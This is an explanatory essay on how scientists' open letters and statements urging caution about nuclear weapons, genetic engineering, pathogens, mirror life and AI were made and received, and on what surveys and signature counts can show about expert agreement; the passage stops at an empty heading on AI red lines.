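# Scientists' Public Calls for Caution about Technology, and What Surveys of Their Agreement Show

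## What counts as a public call for caution

A call for caution is a public statement in which people with technical knowledge urge others to study, oversee, slow or stop a technology because of its dangers. Physicists made such calls about nuclear weapons from the 1940s on, biologists made them about genetic engineering in the 1970s, and computer scientists now make them about artificial intelligence. A call can be a magazine article by one engineer or a one-paragraph statement signed by several thousand people. Some of the people who make these calls build the technology they warn about. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons.

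Readers can weigh the argument in these statements, or they can count the names to infer what scientists think. To make that inference, they need to know how the names were collected.

### Who picks the participants

An open letter is a text addressed to governments, companies or the public that its organisers write and invite others to sign. Signers choose themselves, and the letter doesn't count people who disagree or never heard of it, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers in a field share its view. Letters on opposite sides of the same question can both attract many signatures. In 2022 more than 380 academics signed a letter against making solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) a normal option in climate policy, and in 2023 more than 110 signed another letter that called for faster research on it.

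For an expert statement, the organisers approach people they have chosen and publish the names of those who agree. They can therefore exclude celebrities and cranks. But a missing name is hard to interpret, because the person may have refused or may never have been invited.

When a scientific society produces a report, its governing body appoints a committee, whose members gather evidence, argue over a draft and usually send it to outside reviewers. The committee can explain its reasons at length. Most of the society's members never vote on the report, so a conclusion attributed to "the academy" is generally that of one or two dozen people.

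In a survey of researchers, the investigators choose whom to invite, and the people invited choose whether to answer. Respondents can record disagreement, which readers of an open letter have no visible way to do. The same is true of a public poll, for which a polling company picks a sample meant to resemble the population. Such a poll is evidence of what voters would accept, but it is very weak evidence that a technology is dangerous, because most respondents know little about it.

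A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which investigators draw those they invite. A frame of conference authors, for instance, leaves out engineers who never publish. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on what counts as answering. If investigators invite 1,000 people, 400 start the questionnaire, 300 finish it and the analysis uses 250, the investigators could legitimately report a response rate of 40%, 30% or 25%.

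Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who do not answer a survey hold different views from those who do. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers worry about a technology and 700 do not. If 40% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, the survey receives 120 worried answers and 70 others, which suggests that 63% of researchers worry when the true figure is 30%. A low response rate does not produce this error by itself. If 19% of each group had replied, the survey would still have received 190 answers, but about 30% of them would have been from worried researchers.

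A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from how investigators phrase a question rather than from its subject. For example, "Should the government allow this research?" and "Should the government forbid this research?" offer the same choice, but the share of people who say no to the first may differ from the share who say yes to the second.

### What "runaway" means: Bill Joy's essay

Many people who call for caution argue that those who should control a technology are losing control of it. A well-known example is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which the computer scientist Bill Joy published in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had written an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student and had helped develop the Java programming language. Markoff (2000) reported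 that, until then, such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

Joy wrote about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). "Runaway" has two senses in his argument that are easy to confuse.

A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus, or a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself from surrounding material, can multiply after a single release. Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy by the chief scientist of Xerox and a Berkeley social researcher, describes the frightening case as technologies that, once released, "neither need nor respond to further human intervention". Access also differs. Nuclear weapons require uranium processing and other large works that are hard to hide or afford. In *Technology and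 Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) told an audience in October 1999 that the newer technologies would more likely be small, portable and within reach of small groups.

The other sense concerns the developers. Joy warned that "a process can take on a life of its own". The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) quoted his statement that humanity was entering the century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". The mechanism he had in mind was largely commercial. A company that stops work on a profitable technology loses the profit, and its competitors carry on, so the danger remains. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if every one of them would prefer that all stop together. Joy thought that military control had restrained many earlier dangerous technologies and that the market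 would not do the same.

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons as a precedent, and he thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts of intelligent machines had helped to alarm Joy, accepted most of Joy's diagnosis. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, says that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers technically impossible. He also agreed with Joy about competition, but argued that it would defeat a broad ban. If giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", nobody will do it, and banning a broad field will only drive the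 work underground, to people with fewer scruples. Competition makes Joy's warning urgent, but it is also the main reason to doubt that his remedy could work. Joy had no good answer to this in 2000, and told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

### The charge of neo-Luddism

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and "neo-Luddite" is a label for people who seem hostile to modern technology as such. On 13 March 2000, the day the issue with Joy's essay appeared, Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, a post to an internet mailing list, called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found nothing bizarre about it except that a man like Joy had written it. Joy had made the charge easy by discussing Theodore Kaczynski, the convicted bomber who wanted to bring down industrial society. Joy called Kaczynski's actions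 murderous but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

Joy's defenders usually point to his background as a technologist. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, call him "no luddite" and "an awe-inspiring technologist". Their longer reply adds that Einstein and Oppenheimer, who both voiced early doubts about nuclear technology, were "hardly Luddites" either. Joy's later career is consistent with this defence. By 2006 he was a venture capitalist, and in an interview with Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, he described a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic preparedness and another $100 million for new materials. Kurzweil quotes Kaczynski at surprising length and agrees with him that nobody can neatly separate the benefits of technology from its risks.

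This refutes the charge about Joy's temperament but does much less to defend his proposal, because a man who loves machines can still propose giving up many useful ones. The philosopher Max More made this objection in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment is unworkable because six billion people will not all agree to forgo technologies with huge medical, material and military uses, and unethical because those technologies might cure diseases that afflict billions. The objection is stronger the more a proposal would give up, so it is strong against relinquishing nanotechnology but rather weak against relinquishing one type of self-copying machine.

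Other critics doubted the forecast. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. Brown and Duguid complained more specifically that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step guaranteed all the others. In 1974 nuclear experts still expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 existed by then. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had greatly slowed the industry, and Brown and Duguid saw similar forces already affecting genetically modified crops.

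This is a good reason to distrust straight-line forecasts. But protest and regulation work over years, on industries with customers and head offices, and it isn't obvious how they would help in the days after someone released a self-copying organism. The record of failed prophecies is also harder to read than Myhrvold suggests. Brown and Duguid themselves say that Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that machines would crush society, helped to prevent what they foretold, because people acted on the alarm. A warning that works will look mistaken afterwards. (One part of their own reply has aged badly. They thought computer science "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language, and language models have since refuted that.)

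### The ladder of requests

Much of the quarrel over Joy was about how much he was asking for. It helps to arrange requests by strength, from voicing concern at the bottom to prohibition at the top. Here is one sentence for each rung, all about an invented technology, soil microbes that engineers have designed to spread by themselves:

1. Voice concern: "These microbes could do damage that nobody can undo."
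2. Fund safety research: "Governments should pay for research on how to kill the microbes after a release."
3. Impose oversight: "No laboratory should release a strain without a licence from an independent inspector."
4. Prepare the means to slow down: "Governments should agree now on how they would detect and halt releases, in case they ever need to."
5. Pause for a time: "All laboratories should stop releases for two years."
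6. Prohibit: "Nobody should ever release such a microbe."

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to an activity, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

A person can consistently sign the sentence about safety research and reject the one about prohibition, since each stronger measure requires giving up more and rests on further assumptions. Someone who wants a licence system has to believe that inspectors can tell a safe strain from a dangerous one. A two-year pause makes sense only if laboratories elsewhere will observe it, or if the delay is worth having even when they don't. A permanent ban gives up every benefit the microbes might have brought.

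A person can also support a strong restriction in one area without supporting ordinary oversight in another. In his 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy still wanted limits on access to dangerous information, which is one of the stronger kinds of request. Yet he also suggested that drug makers should no longer need a regulator's approval, and should instead have to convince an insurer's actuary that a drug was safe.

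The ladder ranks requests by strength but not by scope, and Kurzweil's position shows why scope matters. He rejected relinquishment of whole fields but endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example he gave was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which called on engineers to give up building physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The guideline amounts to a prohibition, the top rung, but a very narrow one. He also liked a design in which replicators cannot copy themselves without instructions from a secure central server, and he wanted oversight by regulators. A reader told only that Kurzweil opposed relinquishment, or only that he supported it, will misjudge how far he stood from Joy.

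### Three things "scientists agree on caution" can mean

The sentence "scientists agree on caution" may mean that scientists think a danger is possible, that they think it likely enough to worry about, or that they think a particular restriction wise. A little notation shows how far apart these claims are. Let p₀ be the probability of a disaster if nobody restricts the technology, p₁ the probability under some restriction, H the harm the disaster would do, and C the cost of the restriction, including the benefits people forgo. To call the danger possible is to say that p₀ is above zero. To call it worth worrying about is to say that p₀ × H is large. The restriction is wise, on this simple accounting, only if

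(p₀ − p₁) × H > C.

Experts who agree on p₀ and H can still disagree about the restriction, because they may differ on p₁ or C. Suppose everyone puts p₀ at 10%. One expert expects all laboratories to obey a ban and puts p₁ at 2%. Another expects only the careful laboratories to obey, so that careless ones do the remaining work, and puts p₁ at 12%. The second expert should reject the ban even if C is zero.

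In his reply to Joy, More grants that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically cut the odds of human extinction and sacrificed little. He denies that either condition holds. He puts the chance of a worldwide halt at practically zero, and he expects a partial one to "frighteningly increase the chances of disaster" by disarming responsible people. More also worried about runaway artificial intelligence, so a survey that measured only worry would have grouped him with Joy.

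The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos disagreed with Joy at an earlier step in the argument, the move from possible to likely. In Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he asked for "a clear line between what is imagined and what is likely", and he opposed stopping research until more than imagination supported the claim of danger. He argued more generally that nobody foresees what inventions lead to. The builders of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for example, wanted to save money on computers. That is true, but it is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as to doubt confident alarm. Dertouzos also saw nothing in foreseeable research that would lead to intelligent machines, a judgement that is now out of date.

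A person can also support a restriction without expecting the worst. Joy told Huang in 2006 that he did not believe humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". He thought the risk of a large enough mess justified limits on what scientists publish.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed completely on one such limit in 2005, though five years earlier they had disagreed about giving up nanotechnology. That year scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US health department put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They argued that scientists could publish particular findings, such as which mutation helps to explain the virus's virulence, and share the full sequence only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances.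 They also wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a large programme to develop defences against new viruses.

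## What earlier warnings by physicists and biologists changed

When a government restricts a technology soon after scientists have warned about it, the scientists usually get the credit. They may not deserve it, because the government may have acted for other reasons, or done something quite different from what they asked. To show that a statement influenced a policy decision, a historian has to establish four things:

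- Timing: the scientists made the statement before officials took the decision.
- Receipt: the officials received the statement or cited it.
- Match: the officials did what the scientists had requested.
- Difference: the officials would probably not have taken the decision without the statement.

Whether a warning made a difference is by far the hardest thing to establish. Historians can't observe what would have happened in 1963 without a petition, so they look at what officials worried about in private and what else happened shortly before the decision. A citation proves little by itself, since an official who has already decided may quote a scientist who agrees with him.

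### The atomic scientists in 1945

Chemists and physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory did much of the early work on the atomic bomb, and in June 1945 some of them tried to influence how the United States would use it. The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton told the Chicago staff about this the next day, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and seven of them, under James Franck, wrote a reply by 11 June.

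*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American nuclear monopoly could not last, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. It also argued that only an international agreement, not a bigger stockpile, could protect American cities from a surprise attack. Other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb "on the desert or a barren island" before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public then approved.

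The Franck Report also considered what to do if international control was hopeless. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early, and the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret and extend its lead. The report's rough estimate was that other nations would need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years later.

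The Franck Report's good forecasting didn't help its case. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. Compton attached a note objecting that Franck's committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The Interim Committee also had its own scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (16 June 1945), they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that other scientists disagreed and claimed no special competence in political or military problems, but their advice gave officials who wanted to use the bomb the support of four eminent physicists.

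The physicist Leo Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, next petitioned President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Kenneth Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves kept it from Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

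The United States and its allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, and Japan's government dismissed them before the first bomb fell. The terms probably weren't detailed enough for Szilard, because they left out the emperor's future. His petition deserves no credit for this sequence, though someone who only compared its requests with events might give it some.

The Chicago scientists' collective view is less clear than the petition suggests. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 secret ballots that July. The most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 26% preferred an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives watching, followed by the same chance to surrender. Of the rest, 15% would have let the military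 use the bomb in whatever way worked best, and 13% opposed any military use in that war. So 85% wanted something short of immediate full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed full use in the end. Either side could have cited the poll, particularly because a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean dropping the bomb on a military target.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The Franck Report and the petition were secret, so they were not public calls for caution. The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a public one in London ten years later, on 9 July 1955. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They added that, among the experts, "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further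 their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories did not quite agree on the text. The geneticist Hermann Muller, for example, added a note that any reduction in arms must be balanced and cover all armaments.

The four tests are hard to apply to such a request, because no particular government decision could have granted it. But the signatories also asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger, and scientists did. The first Pugwash Conference took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist who paid for it had a lodge. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War kept meeting for decades.

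Many people believe these meetings shaped treaties. Rethinking Security (2025) lists the 1963 test ban, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the agreements on nuclear proliferation and on biological and chemical weapons. For the missile treaty, at least, there is a plausible explanation of how the meetings could have had an influence. Soviet participants did not at first accept that missile defences were dangerous. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe how the Americans tried to persuade them that each side should limit its defences, so that both could still retaliate and neither would dare to attack. The two governments agreed to such limits in the 1972 treaty.

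Much of the testimony about Pugwash's influence, however, comes from people with a stake in the question. Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it. In a 1972 report that Evangelista found particularly valuable in the Moscow archives, the head of the Soviet group was trying to justify continued government support. Governments could also influence the scientists, as in China, where the government controlled the delegation and used it to pursue state interests.

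The 1963 test ban is weaker evidence of Pugwash's influence than the missile treaty is. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the "black box" scheme for monitoring seismic activity with sealed instruments. It would have helped governments check for underground tests, which the test ban left legal.

### Pauling's petition and the 1963 test ban

The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, made a much more specific request, an end to nuclear testing. In 1957 he wrote to thousands of American scientists and received over two thousand positive replies within ten days. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in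 space and under water.

The petition came before the treaty, and the American president knew of Pauling's campaign. But the treaty only partly matched what the petition asked for. Burr and Montford point out in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the superpowers made underground tests routine and kept developing weapons. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

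It is unclear whether there would have been a treaty without Pauling, but public alarm began before his appeal. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini Atoll, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whose crew later died. That May, three years before Pauling wrote his letter, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and was considering a halt to tests. In 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, which gave parents reason to worry with or without a petition.

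But fallout measurements and scientists' warnings partly overlap as explanations, because somebody had to explain what the measurements meant. The historian Wittner (2023), in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, cites Pauling's 1957 prediction that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths. Wittner also quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warning Eisenhower that political losses would outweigh "the slight military gains" of further testing. So officials responded to public opinion, which scientists had helped to form.

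The effect of scientists with official positions is easier to trace. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect most nuclear tests. The day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He was also under pressure from the Soviets, who had stopped testing in March. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

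The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the treaty's timing better than the petition does. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. After the crisis both leaders wanted to reduce tension, and in December Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. A complete ban failed because he offered two or three inspections a year and the Americans wanted more. President Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. The protest movement played a part too. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-chaired an anti-nuclear group, carried messages between the two leaders and helped write Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June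 1963, which Khrushchev greatly admired.

The governments gave up the tests that spread the most fallout and kept testing underground, which suggests that fallout mattered. But underground tests were also the hardest to detect, so disputes about inspections would have led to the same treaty. Public fear of fallout was probably necessary for it, and scientists contributed to that fear. The 9,235 signatures were much less likely to have been necessary. In slides for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel uses the test ban to illustrate the modest claim that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged.

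### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1973 biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into a bacterium that would then copy it, a technique called recombinant DNA that is the basis of genetic engineering. Researchers at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who had shelved one of his own experiments in 1971 because of colleagues' fears. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT in April 1974 to decide what to say.

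In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They wanted the halt to last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and some questions had been answered. They also urged caution about splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the following year.

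Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as universally observed. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the general halt with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, while still deferring the most dangerous ones. For some experiments, researchers would also have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH committee, created in October 1974, met the day after the conference closed. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, and laboratories had to follow them to keep their NIH grants.

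This case passes all four tests. The letter came first, Berg's group addressed it to the official who could act, and the NIH did what they asked. It's also hard to see why the NIH would have moved so soon without the letter, since no accident had happened and no public campaign was demanding rules in 1974.

Critics have complained ever since that the organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Most participants were scientists, and many wanted to use the technique. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of citizens to review them. The board allowed the work early the next year with some extra precautions. The guidelines did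 not bind private companies. In November 1974, during the earlier halt, Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two signers of the letter, had developed. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

These complaints are fair, but the narrow agenda is probably also why 150 people could agree in four days. Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. The feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, and James Watson, a signer, came to regret the whole affair. By 1977 Berg was less sure too. Distillations quotes him telling a television interviewer that the halt was right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would say about doing it again.

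### Rival statements about dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus would escape and cause a pandemic. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for a year, and then resumed it.

In July 2014 scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, among them the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, asked researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such research safely and that medicine needed it. Both statements attracted hundreds of signatures. On 17 October the White House announced a pause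 in new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

The pause closely matched the Cambridge request, but federal laboratories had also reported alarming incidents that summer. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, another of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. The Cambridge group and the White House both cited these incidents. The accidents may well have caused both the statement and the pause, in which case the statement's main contribution was to give officials a measure they could adopt quickly. The episode shows that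 officials can adopt a restriction even when a list of experts opposes it, although opposing experts had helped to defeat Franck in 1945.

### The call for a halt to heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, making changes that their own children could inherit. The following March, in *Nature*, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which any country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, weighed the case openly and found broad agreement in its society. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

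Governments never adopted that global moratorium. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee did say in the same month that clinical use would be irresponsible for the time being, and the WHO's director-general later asked regulators everywhere not to allow it. But the WHO had set up the committee in December 2018, in response to He Jiankui's experiment. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and since 2015 Congress had barred American regulators from considering applications. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR editing method, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a new international moratorium, lasting ten years. Most of the official activity in 2019 was a response to He's announcement and would have happened without the letter.

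### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concerns that such bacteria might evade immune systems, cause disease in people, animals and plants, and spread widely because they would lack natural predators. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the authors had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believed nobody was now trying to make mirror bacteria.

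Official bodies reacted quickly to a danger that doesn't exist yet. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference in June 2025, and meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies followed. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, under which scientists and funders would make voluntary commitments, as a step towards government regulation. The WHO published questions and answers on the subject in February 2026, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

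Scientists disagree about where the restrictions should begin. Individual mirror molecules can't multiply, and they might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. United Nations University, introducing a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, calls the risks of these molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. But chemists who make larger and larger mirror molecules are also developing some of the parts for a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to two articles that *Nature* published in the same week on whether and how to restrict this research.

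The warning about mirror life came early and reached the people it was meant for, and funders' refusals to support the work match its recommendations. It probably also helped put mirror life on the agenda, since hardly any official body had discussed it before. Its effect on laboratories is much harder to judge, because nobody was making the mirror bacteria it warned against, and nobody has yet had to give up one that was nearly finished.

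### What the successes had in common

The Berg letter is the one clear success among these cases. The 2014 statement and the mirror-life warning are partial successes, and the campaign against nuclear tests may be one too. In all four, only a few actors had to cooperate. In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another. In 1963 three governments did nearly all the nuclear testing. Embryo editing is different because CRISPR is cheap and thousands of laboratories use it, so one determined researcher was able to break an informal consensus.

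In the biological cases, funders could also enforce the request. A biologist who ignored the NIH guidelines risked losing a grant, and the White House carried out the 2014 pause by withholding money. Funders lose this leverage when researchers can get money elsewhere, as Genentech did in the late 1970s.

The successful requests were mostly specific and easy to reverse. Berg's group named two types of experiment and said when researchers could resume them, so an official could agree without deciding the future of genetics. The group was asking for a pause followed by oversight. But Szilard's petition failed even though it was also specific and left Truman free to use the bomb later. Lander's group proposed a time limit and still did not get a moratorium.

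Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt to their own experiments, which made it difficult to accuse them of exaggerating for gain, and some scientists who wrote the mirror-life warning did much the same. This surely helped their credibility, but such a sacrifice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to change policy. Most signers of Szilard's petition could not continue working in the weapons industry, many because they could not get security clearance. Two undated lists in the same archive file as the petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", apparently so that officials could retaliate, and at least 17 of the 70 were junior scientists or research assistants with little protection. The president never saw their names, so their sacrifice had no effect on him. In 2014, by contrast, leading researchers who made the modified flu viruses signed the rival statement,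 and the government paused the funding anyway.

There are so few cases, and several of these features so often appear together, that nobody can say how much each one mattered. How badly someone powerful wanted to proceed may explain as much as any of them. By 1945 the American government had spent years building a weapon that it expected to end a war. In 1974 Berg's group asked for a delay of some months in experiments that no army or industry yet depended on.

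## What the statements on artificial intelligence ask for

Scientists worried about artificial intelligence have issued statements at every level of caution, from voicing concern to calling for prohibition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed statements at most of these levels. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. All three signed a 2015 open letter calling for research, but LeCun has not signed the later statements that expressed more alarm.

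### Research, a pause and a single sentence

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. The institute attached a list of open questions in computer science, law and economics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter is best classed as a call to fund safety research, and it would probably have inconvenienced no one.

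Eight years later the same institute asked for much more. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful, at once and for no less than six months. The signatories wanted the pause to cover every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Nobody can measure how powerful a model will be before training it, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. The letter also contained several milder requests, for independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research. Anyone who signed mainly for the audits is still counted as supporting the pause.

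More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most leaders of AI companies did not. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Elon Musk as the only exception, but Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed.

People who did not sign the letter had very different reasons, and a missing name might belong to someone who wanted less restraint, more restraint, or restraint of something else. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted an indefinite halt, thought the letter asked for too little. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others considered it sensationalist and a distraction from harms that AI systems were already causing.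 LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Hinton said after leaving Google that he had not wanted to criticise the company while he worked there.

Two months later, several people who had not signed the earlier letter signed a far shorter text. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aims to make this easier. It therefore asks for little by design. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Gates, Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others signed it, but LeCun did not. Ray Kurzweil, who had opposed Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, could sign without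 contradicting himself because the statement does not commit its signatories to giving anything up.

In May 2024, just before a government summit in Seoul, Hinton, Bengio and 23 co-authors went further and asked governments to be ready to license the development of the most capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. The University of Oxford (2024) described their article in *Science* as an "expert consensus paper", but the consensus was only among its 25 authors, who had not polled their field. Theirs was an early request to prepare the means to slow development, and most of them were academics.

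### Red lines that nobody has drawn yet

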